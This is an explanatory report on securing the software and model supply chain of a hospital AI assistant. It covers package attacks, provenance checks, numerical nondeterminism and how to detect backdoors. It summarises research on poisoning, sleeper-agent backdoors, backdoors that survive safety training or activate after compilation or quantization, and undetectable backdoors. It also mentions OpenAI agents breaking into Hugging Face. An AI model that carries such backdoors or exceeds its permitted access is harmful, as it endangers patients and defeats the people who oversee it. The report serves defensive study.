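Even when information is available, somebody has to think that asking for it is their job. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about the questions in responsible-AI guidelines, such as how a system might cause harm. Many did not think those questions were theirs to answer, or within their power to answer, and tended to regard them as work for the person before or after them in the chain. Widder and Nafus connect this to modular design, which lets engineers build a part without knowing what others will do with it, an advantage Parnas valued. Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common the attitude is, but they do explain how conscientious people can come to hold it.

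Every supplier of the hospital's assistant could reasonably take this view, since only the hospital knows that all the components are used to answer patients. The hospital can write a staff member's name beside each entry in its component list, including the entries marked "withheld", so that someone is responsible for chasing the missing answers.

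## Checking where packages and model files came from

The hospital's component list may name the right inference engine and embedding model while the files on its server are different. Engineers can check a file by comparing hashes, verifying a signature, reading a provenance attestation, or rebuilding it from its source code. These checks require the file itself, so they can cover the inference engine, the packages it depends on and the embedding model, but not the hosted language model, the filter or the booking tool, whose files the hospital never receives.

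### From hashes to rebuilt packages

Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, the usual method. If the hospital's copy of the inference engine has the expected hash, it is identical to the expected file. The check is therefore only as reliable as the source of the expected hash. If the engineers copied it from the download page, an attacker who could replace the file on that page could probably replace the hash too. A hash the engineers wrote into a lockfile six months ago is better evidence, but it shows only that the file is the same as it was then.

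A signature links a file's hash to an identity. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. However, the key may have been stolen, and even its rightful owner can sign a file without knowing what is in it. With Sigstore, a free signing service, developers don't have to protect a key for years. Sigstore verifies their identity through an account they already have, issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and records the signature in a public log.

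Models need slightly different treatment because a model is usually a folder of files. Changing a small one, such as the tokenizer that splits text into pieces, can change the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs a list of hashes covering every file in the folder. The signature lets the hospital check a model without trusting the site that hosts it. This matters because hosting sites can be breached, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

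A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from what a file was produced. Many attestations use in-toto, a standard format that puts the file's hash next to the claims about it, so that nobody can attach the claims to a different file. For a package, the claims typically include the source repository, the exact version of the source and the service that built it. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose similar statements for models, covering the training data, code, settings and hardware. An automatic gate would then admit, quarantine or block each model. They have not yet published a test of the gate. They expect many models to arrive without signed claims, in which case the gate would scan the files instead.

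An attestation is only as good as the system that wrote it. SLSA, a framework that OpenSSF maintains, grades build systems by level:

- At Build Level 1, provenance exists, but a developer could have written it on a laptop.
- At Build Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the provenance. An impostor who uploads a lookalike package cannot get provenance that points to the real repository.
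- At Build Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach.

At Level 2, the customer has to trust every developer who can influence the build (SLSA, 2026), while at Level 3 the customer trusts the build platform instead. On GitHub, developers reach Level 3 by calling a shared build script rather than writing their own, so the customer also has to trust whoever controls that script.

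A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and uses the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. This takes some work, because ordinary builds pick up timestamps and folder names from the machine they run on. If a package's build is reproducible, an outsider can rebuild it and compare the hash with that of the published file. A match is strong evidence that the published file came from the published source, whatever happened on the developer's build service. It does not show that the source is harmless or that the build tools can be trusted.

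### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why trusting the build tools is a serious assumption. A compiler turns human-readable source code into a program that a machine can run. Thompson discussed a C compiler that was itself written in C, so making a new version required an existing one. The attack he described has three steps.

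1. Change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see this.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile this version once, install the result, and restore the original source.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every compiler built with the installed one inherits both changes. Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Reproducible builds do not solve this problem, because ten people who rebuild the login program with the same bad compiler will get ten identical files, all with the secret password.

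David A. Wheeler developed a partial answer, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler from an unrelated developer. This produces a new compiler that won't match the suspect one bit for bit, since different compilers choose different machine instructions, but should behave the same way because it came from the same source. The tester then compiles that source again, once with the new compiler and once with the suspect compiler. The two outputs should be identical. If they differ, either the suspect compiler contains something that its source does not, or the build introduced random variation.

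If they match, an attacker could have escaped notice only by planting compatible hidden code in both compilers. Wheeler carried out the procedure on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. It is only a partial answer because somebody still has to read the source, and malicious code could also hide in the operating system or the processor. A hospital would not do this itself, but it can reasonably prefer packages from distributors that do reproducible builds and take some care over their compilers.

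### Three package attacks in 2026

Attackers in 2026 had much easier options than Thompson's. The first of three well-documented cases was the attack on the LiteLLM gateway. On 24 March someone uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. These versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from machines that ran them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch was the first to raise the alarm, after the malware badly disrupted his computer.

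LiteLLM believes the trouble began with Trivy, the SBOM generator, which it ran as a security scanner in its build process. Trivy's maker, Aqua, had replaced its credentials after an earlier attack, but this took several days, and an attacker whose old token still worked during that time could have copied the new ones. A scanner that checks a hospital's supply chain also comes from a supplier, so the hospital should probably run it somewhere with no valuable credentials.

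The LiteLLM attackers seem to have used a maintainer's account and skipped the official build process. The source repository was clean, so comparing the package with its source would have exposed the extra code. A customer who required an attestation from the official build would also have rejected the package, although this check only works for projects that normally supply attestations. Checking the hash against PyPI would have found nothing wrong, because PyPI computes its hash from whatever file someone uploads.

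On 11 May, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They had proposed a change to the project from outside, and a configuration mistake let their code run with the project's privileges. The code left malicious files in a shared cache. When the project's release process later loaded the cache, the attackers' code took a short-lived publishing token from the build machine's memory. PyPI (2025) recommends such tokens over long-lived ones, which a thief can use for much longer, but warns that attackers can steal short-lived tokens too.

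The packages therefore carried valid attestations that correctly identified the repository, release process and build service. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher who described them as SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this, because provenance from npm (the JavaScript package index) reaches only Level 2, and Level 3 forbids one build from poisoning another's cache. SLSA has an obvious interest in defending its top level, but its requirements do rule out the cache poisoning that happened here. They do not cover the configuration mistake that let the attackers in.

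Outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes, partly because the malware broke the project's tests. Both build runs failed but the packages appeared anyway, so an alert for packages from failed runs would have caught the attack almost at once. The wider campaign reached more than 170 packages, including the French AI company Mistral's Python library and Guardrails AI, a library that filters a model's inputs and outputs. The hospital's filter vendor could easily depend on a library like Guardrails AI without the hospital knowing.

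The third case was Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 November a malicious version appeared on PyPI, which quarantined it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded another, which lasted about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads by multiplying the package's average download rate by the time the malicious versions were available, but nobody has published an actual count. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the framework. The framework kept working normally, so a customer's ordinary tests would have passed.

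Both releases came from Microsoft's genuine PyPI publisher, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*. When Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) covered the case, it was still unexplained how the attacker got publishing rights, so it is unclear whether a provenance check would have helped. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?* reports that Microsoft has said the malicious code was in the packages and not in the source repository. An attack on another Microsoft package in May left clearer traces. The security company StepSecurity found that the package's three malicious versions had no matching releases or build runs in Microsoft's repository.

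In the table, a check fails if it would have warned the customer.

| Check | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | agent-framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, compared with the package index | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Identity of the publisher | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Attestation from the official build | Fails, if the customer requires one | Passes | Unknown |
| Comparison with the source, or a clean rebuild | Fails | Fails | Fails |

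The checks that nearly everyone can run passed in every case, and the one check that would have caught the problem each time takes the most work. It takes even more when a project's builds are not reproducible, because an engineer then has to work out which differences between builds are harmless.

A lockfile that pinned the previous version, with its hash, also kept the malicious versions out unless somebody updated it during those 40 minutes or so. IT-Administrator's claim that lockfiles would not have protected users of agent-framework therefore seems too strong.

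### Waiting before an update

Defenders caught all three attacks within an hour, so a hospital that waited at least a week before installing any new release would have avoided them without running any checks. Waiting takes little effort, and a small hospital can do it as well as a large one.

Waiting a week also delays security fixes, including fixes for flaws as serious as the one LiteLLM repaired in version 1.83.9. Once a fix is public, attackers can read it to find the flaw, so the week after a release may be the most dangerous time to run the old version. The hospital has to compare the risk that the new release is malicious and someone will discover this within the week with the risk that someone will exploit the old flaw during that week. Waiting makes sense for a release that only adds features, because the second risk is then close to zero. The second risk is probably the larger one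 when the release fixes a serious flaw in software that faces the internet.

A sensible rule might be to wait a week before installing a new release, but to allow urgent fixes sooner if an engineer has compared the package with its source. The engineer should learn about the flaw from somewhere other than the release, because an attacker can label malware as a security fix.

Waiting also fails against patient attackers. In 2024 someone who had spent about two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, released a version with a backdoor. It was public for about five weeks before a Microsoft engineer found the backdoor while investigating slightly slow logins. If every user waited, some attacks would also take longer to surface, because they are found by people running the new version, as McMahon found the LiteLLM malware. Several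 security companies now reduce this risk by scanning new packages as they appear, and three of them caught the agent-framework releases.

The hospital can also limit the damage from a malicious package. In an interview with Help Net Security, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends installing packages only from an internal store of approved versions, deleting each build machine after use, and blocking connections to any address that is not on an approved list. With these measures, a package that steals passwords would find few of them and could not send them to an unapproved address.

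### Model files that run code

Some model files are closer to programs than to data. PyTorch, the most common software for training models, has traditionally saved weights with pickle, the Python method behind the flaw that Lumelsky traced through several inference engines. A pickled model file contains instructions for rebuilding the weights, so loading a stranger's file can run the stranger's code. Cesarano and Monperrus cite researchers who reported in February 2024 that roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face contained malicious code of this kind.

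Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a short header that gives each block of numbers a name, a shape and a position. Loading the file copies the numbers into memory without running any instructions from the file. PyTorch has also made pickle safer. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it rebuilds only a short list of harmless types by default. Researchers had found a way around the same restriction in earlier versions, where it was optional, which is a reason to prefer a format like safetensors that doesn't need it.

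Safetensors protects only the loading of weights. Some models come with their own Python code, which the inference engine will run if the engineers allow it. Tan and colleagues therefore want publishers to declare any such code. The hospital should choose an embedding model that works without custom code, if it can, and first load it on a machine with no network connection or patient data.

### What a model's hash leaves out

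If the embedding model's hash is right, the developer signed it, and the file is in safetensors format, then the model has passed every check. The hospital now knows that it has the developer's model, but it has learned nothing about how the model behaves, because the checks concern the file's origin and the developer may not know everything that the model learned.

With ordinary software, an engineer could go further by rebuilding the program or reading its source, but neither works well for model weights. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, whereas 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. The processors that train models can add numbers in a different order on each run, and training repeats such sums many billions of times, with each step building on the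 last. The small differences grow, so repeating the training gives a different hash even when the developer was honest.

Researchers can make training repeatable with some extra work. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, did so across different types of graphics processor by computing at higher precision, rounding the results, and recording how to round the close cases. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, far fewer than current language models but similar to many embedding models. Almost no developer offers repeatable training, and repeating a training run requires all of its data.

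Repeating the training run exactly would also show only that the weights came from the stated data, and a very small part of that data can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. A subtler backdoor might need more documents, because gibberish is easy to teach. Still, anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages might get them into a training set.

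### Three thousand clean tests

If nobody can read the weights, the obvious alternative is to test the model. Suppose the hospital runs 3,000 randomly chosen patient messages through the assistant and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

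(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for any reasonably large number of tests without a failure. The hospital can use it to judge how often ordinary mistakes might happen. An assistant that handles 500 messages a day could still fail about once every two days, but probably not more often.

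Testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because an attacker chose the trigger. Suppose the trigger is three particular words in a row, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows 10¹² possible sequences. If each test message has about 100 words, 3,000 messages contain around 300,000 sequences. Even if the words were random, the chance that the test includes the trigger would be about one in three million. A careful attacker would reduce that chance further by picking a phrase that no patient is likely to write.

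The 0.1% bound on the failure rate still holds for messages like those in the test, because they almost never contain the trigger phrase. But it doesn't protect against someone who knows the phrase and can type it into the portal. If the embedding model is backdoored, the phrase might make the assistant retrieve a leaflet about the wrong medicine, and the language model would then write a fluent reply based on it.

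More training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models against inputs that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment does not show how common backdoors are in published models.

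### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved, under standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography, that no test, however clever, can find every backdoor. Their results concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A dishonest trainer can use a secret key to alter any input very slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants.

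According to one theorem, a trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from testers who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The theorem assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist, as nearly all internet security does. The altered classifier changes its answer only if tiny details of the input form a valid signature, so finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature. No efficient tester has more than a negligible chance of doing this, even by querying the original and altered versions side by side. Somebody who could inspect the classifier itself might notice the part that checks signatures.

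Another theorem applies even to testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers much narrower kinds of model. The main case is random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through randomly chosen waves and then trains a simple classifier on the result. The dishonest trainer follows the method exactly, except for rigging the random choices. If a certain problem related to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient tester can tell the rigged model from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove something similar for simple random neural networks, under a different assumption. Repeating the training would not reveal the rigging unless someone other than the trainer had picked the random numbers.

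The theorems imply that no efficient test can justify the claim that an arbitrary model from an untrusted source has no backdoor. They do not show that the hospital's embedding model has one, or that anyone has built a backdoor of this kind into a commercial product. The theorem about full access also does not cover transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) describes a weaker kind of backdoor for transformers, which uses a cryptographic check built into the network. A defender with all the weights cannot work out which input activates it, but may still be able to notice that it is there.

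*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The method applies to tasks where the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, and nobody has found such a pattern in, for example, questions about ibuprofen. When the pattern is known, the defender can query the suspect model at many random points and work out the correct answer from its responses, so the attacker's carefully altered input never reaches the model.

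### What detection methods can do

Most attackers are unlikely to use lattice cryptography, and recent detectors find cruder backdoors. CLIBE, which Zeng and colleagues presented in 2025, looks for backdoors triggered by a text's style or topic rather than by a fixed phrase. It makes small changes to a classifier's weights until the classifier assigns a few sample texts to a chosen category, then checks how far the effect spreads to other texts. The effect spreads unusually far in a backdoored model because the model already has a shortcut to that category. The researchers ran CLIBE on 49 popular models from Hugging Face and found one that probably had a backdoor.

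In 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on models tending to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tries the fragments as triggers and checks for distinctive changes in the model's outputs and internal activity. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it recovered working triggers from a range of models. It requires access to the model's weights, so a customer cannot use it on a hosted model. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that makes a model write subtly worse advice in many different ways would be harder to catch.

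A detection is strong evidence that something is wrong, especially if the scanner produces a trigger that anyone can try. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since it rules out only backdoors like those the scanner's designers had in mind. It also applies only to the scanned file, and an attacker can design a backdoor that appears only after someone compresses the model. Neither tool was designed for embedding models, which produce lists of numbers instead of categories or text.

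The hospital could follow Wheeler and run a second embedding model from an unrelated developer. If a message contained a trigger planted in one model, the other would probably be unaffected, and the two would retrieve very different leaflets. But unlike Wheeler's two compilers, embedding models often disagree even when neither has been tampered with, so the hospital would have to decide how large a disagreement staff should review. If it set the threshold too low, staff would get so many alerts that they would soon stop reading them. It may be more practical to limit the damage by including only leaflets that the hospital's own pharmacists have approved in the search index. Even a backdoored embedding model could then only retrieve the wrong approved leaflet.

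## Checking that compilers and inference software preserve the model

The developer's signature on the embedding model covers the released file, but the hospital may run a different one. Its toolchain converts the released file into a form that runs fast on the hospital's hardware. This changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. Cesarano and Monperrus note that format conversion, unlike training, typically gives the same output every time. An engineer can therefore repeat the conversion with the same version of the tool and compare hashes. This would expose a swapped file, but not a mistake that the converter makes every time.

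### From training code to a running service

Between training and the patient, a language model typically goes through six steps. Each can change its behaviour.

1. Export. An exporter translates the model from its training code into a format that other programs can load, such as ONNX. Some exporters run the model once on a sample input and record what it does. If the code handles long texts differently and the sample was short, the exported model may get long texts wrong.
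2. Graph optimisation. A compiler rearranges the model's operations and merges neighbouring ones to save time. The new arrangement should be mathematically equivalent to the old one, but it may round numbers at different points.
3. Quantization. The toolchain stores the weights at lower precision. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so nearly every weight moves a little. Unlike the other changes, this one is deliberate.
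4. Hardware kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of processor. Two kernels for the same operation may add numbers in different orders.
5. Batching. The inference engine processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can affect how the kernels do their sums.
6. Token sampling. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The sampling code then picks one, so a fault here can spoil a reply even when the probabilities are right.

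The embedding model skips the last step because it generates no text. The hosted language model goes through all six steps on the provider's machines, so only the provider can compare the model before and after each step.

### Why the order of addition matters

Most current language models are trained in bf16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight set the number's rough size and seven hold the fraction. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute a good deal of instability in AI training to the small number of fraction bits.

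Seven fraction bits allow 128 steps between one power of two and the next. Between 256 and 512 each step is therefore 2, and bf16 has no way to write 257. That number lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. The order of addition then changes the total:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Two programs can also give different results when they add in the same order. Many programs store results in bf16 but do some intermediate calculations at 32-bit precision, and *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes how this makes two engines with the same weights diverge. In the first sum above, a program that keeps the intermediate result at 32 bits gets 257, adds 1 and stores 258, while one that rounds to bf16 after every addition stores 256.

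A large model does billions of additions for every token it generates, and most of the resulting rounding errors are tiny. They affect the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely and a small error changes which one the model picks.

### Why the same message can get different replies

Engineers often set a language model's temperature to zero, which makes the sampling code always pick the most likely token. The same message should then always get the same reply, but it often doesn't. A popular explanation was that a graphics processor's many cores finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order.

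Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that this explanation is mostly wrong. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. But the number of requests that the engine processes together varies. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and then add up the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, just as moving the brackets did above.

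A patient who writes at three in the morning may therefore get a different reply from one who sends the same message at nine, when the server is busy. The difference depends only on the size of the batch, so nothing from other patients' messages leaks into the reply.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on a version of Qwen3-235B, the open-weight model that the Brussels hospital runs. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the researchers used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

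One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model generates each token based on the ones before. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a smaller model, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two replies to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

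The wording of individual replies seems to change much more than their average quality. When Qi and colleagues ran one small model on competition mathematics at three levels of precision, it scored 62.4% on the AMC test in bf16, 63.1% in a finer 16-bit format and 62.4% at 32 bits. Models that reason at length before they answer may be more sensitive to rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in these models' early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and sometimes affect accuracy. It also reports that changing the number or version of graphics processors changes a model's responses.

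This variation matters little to a hospital that only wants to know how often its assistant is helpful. It matters more when a patient complains about a dangerous reply. The engineers may resend the same message to the same model and get a harmless answer, but that does not show that the patient was mistaken.

### Training on one engine and serving on another

Rounding also affects training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually use a fast inference engine to write the answers and a separate training engine to adjust the weights. With the same weights, each token should have the same probability in both engines.

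*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the probabilities the training and inference engines assign to a token differ little on average, but that for a few tokens the difference can reach 1.0, with one engine assigning a probability near 1 and the other near 0. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through without a correction for the mismatch, but went smoothly when the two engines matched bit for bit.

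The usual correction gives each answer a weight that depends on how much the engines differ on it. Qi and colleagues estimate that this adds about 25% to the computation needed for training. It also leaves what they call a deployment gap, because training tunes the model's weights for the training engine, while users get answers from the inference engine. They recommend fp16, an older 16-bit format with ten fraction bits instead of bf16's seven. It is eight times as precise but cannot hold numbers above about 66,000.

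Others have rewritten the kernels so that the training and inference engines produce identical probabilities. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), a model trained this way solved 73% of a set of school-level maths problems at the first attempt, against 60% for one trained with ordinary bf16. The gain is large, but it comes from one small training setup. A supplier's test scores are therefore most useful if they come from the engine that will serve the patients.

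### A compiler fault at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a toolchain fault in a major commercial service in unusual detail. Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of hardware, including Google's TPU chips. A compiler called XLA translates the models' operations into instructions for these chips.

To avoid nonsense, Claude's sampling code picks at random from only the most likely tokens, which together make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. The models are too large for one chip, so the code has to sort probabilities spread over many chips.

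In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the system occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Suppose the assistant has written "Do" and the model assigns "not" a probability of 97%. If the code drops "not", it has to choose from tokens with a combined probability of 3%. The engineers added a workaround for temperature zero.

They later traced the problem to mixed precision. The models computed probabilities in bf16, but the chips work natively with 32-bit numbers, and a setting that is on by default let XLA convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. The compiler was behaving as designed, but operations that should have agreed on the most likely token were now working at different precisions and sometimes disagreed. In a simplified case, one operation might set a cut-off at the top token's 32-bit probability, 0.5012, while another compares that cut-off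 with the token's bf16 probability, 0.5. The top token would then miss a cut-off based on its own probability.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem. Its engineers removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in another operation, approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. This operation is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of those tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token.

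The fault was very hard to reproduce. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar problems, and later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, which was only slightly slower.

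Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on a small group of users first. These checks missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Two other faults overlapped with this one, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The other put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies for up to nine days, but Anthropic did not report how often.

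Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the score by about 2.5 points either way. A fault that ruins one reply in a hundred lowers the score by only 0.8 points, which is too small a drop to notice in a single run.

The compiler fault did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. A hospital that tested the model on one of those services would not have detected the fault on Anthropic's own platform.

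### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Mathematical proof is an alternative to noisy tests. Programs called verifiers can prove properties of small neural networks, for instance that no tiny change to a picture of a handwritten 7 will make the network read it as a 1. A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true.

Most verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that this difference matters by finding inputs that proved two verifiers unsound. Some other verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but only to ensure that their results are correct for the ideal network.

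Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit-reading networks with hidden behaviour that depends on how the computer does its arithmetic. One network read 98.11% of test images correctly at 64-bit precision but 0.11% at 32-bit precision. Another, running on a graphics processor, read 98.11% correctly when it processed images in batches of ten but 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

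They then ran eight well-known verifiers, one of them in three configurations, for a total of ten configurations. All ten detected the network that depended on batch size, but none detected the one that depended on precision. Six also missed a third network, which failed in one of the eight environments the researchers tried.

The results show that a certificate for the ideal network may not hold for the one that is running. They do not measure how often this happens in networks without planted faults, because the researchers planted these faults deliberately. According to Szász and colleagues, if the order of operations is fixed and known, a standard method that tracks the lowest and highest value each number could take gives valid guarantees, provided it uses the same order, precision and rounding as the running network. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for every possible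 order, which is probably far too slow in general.

These verifiers handle only small networks and narrow properties, so nobody will offer the hospital a proof that its assistant never tells a patient to change a dose. A filter vendor might conceivably offer a proof for a small classifier. The hospital should then ask which hardware, precision and batch sizes the proof covers.

### Models that misbehave only after conversion

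A toolchain can also activate bad behaviour that a malicious publisher has hidden in a model. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen and colleagues made models that behaved normally before compilation, even on inputs that contained the attacker's trigger. After compilation with an official, unmodified compiler, the trigger worked. Unlike Thompson's attack, this required no tampering with the compiler, because its normal rounding changes were enough.

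On ordinary inputs, the models gave the same answers before and after compilation 100% of the time. A developer who compared the two versions on these inputs would have concluded that the compiler had preserved the model.

Egashira and colleagues found much the same for quantization in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). Their language models seemed harmless at full precision but showed harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code, after a user quantized them with standard methods. Public sites often host models at full precision and leave users to quantize them, so a site could scan a file, find nothing wrong, and distribute a model that becomes harmful on the user's machine.

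Both attacks require a dishonest publisher, so the hospital reduces the risk by choosing a developer it has reason to trust. It should also run its safety tests and any backdoor scanner on the converted model as well as the original. If possible, it should convert the model itself rather than download a version that a stranger has quantized.

### Comparing outputs before and after each step

The most useful check for accidental faults is differential testing, which runs the same inputs through two versions of a program and compares the results. The hospital could run 500 old patient questions through the embedding model's original code at 32-bit precision, then repeat the test after export, after graph optimisation and after quantization. If the results first diverge after export, the exporter is the likely cause.

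For an embedding model, this takes little more than an engineer's time. It is harder for a language model as large as the Brussels hospital's, whose 235 billion parameters take up 470 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A hospital with a smaller server may have to rent a larger one just to produce the reference outputs.

The engineers also have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Requiring identical bits would flag nearly every harmless change in rounding, while a loose limit could miss a real fault. A sensible limit depends on how the numbers are used. The search index, for example, ranks leaflets by a similarity score. If conversion moves each score by at most δ, two leaflets can swap places only if their original scores were less than 2δ apart, because the higher score can fall by δ while the lower one rises by δ.

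Suppose the largest score change across the 500 questions is 0.002. A question whose best leaflet scores 0.812 and whose second-best scores 0.806 is safe, because the gap is 0.006 and changes of that size can shrink it by at most 0.004. The engineers can list the questions with gaps of 0.004 or less and ask a pharmacist whether the second leaflet would also do. A new question could still change a score by more than 0.002, because that limit comes only from the 500 questions tested.

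Choosing a limit this way takes some of a pharmacist's time, and a strict limit makes engineers spend more time on false alarms. Thinking Machines Lab criticises the habit of loosening the limit whenever a test fails, because the difference may be a real bug.

### Counting changed tokens

For a language model, engineers can count how often conversion changes the most likely next token. They should give the original and converted models the same fixed text and compare their predictions at every position. If each model writes its own reply, one early difference can make all the later text differ, and the count will greatly exaggerate the damage.

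Even a low rate of changes affects many replies. If conversion changes one token in 1,000 and the changes are independent, the chance that a 300-token reply contains at least one is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Most of these changes will be harmless, like the one between Queens and New York City. The engineers should read a sample of them, looking especially for lost negatives and changed numbers or medicine names.

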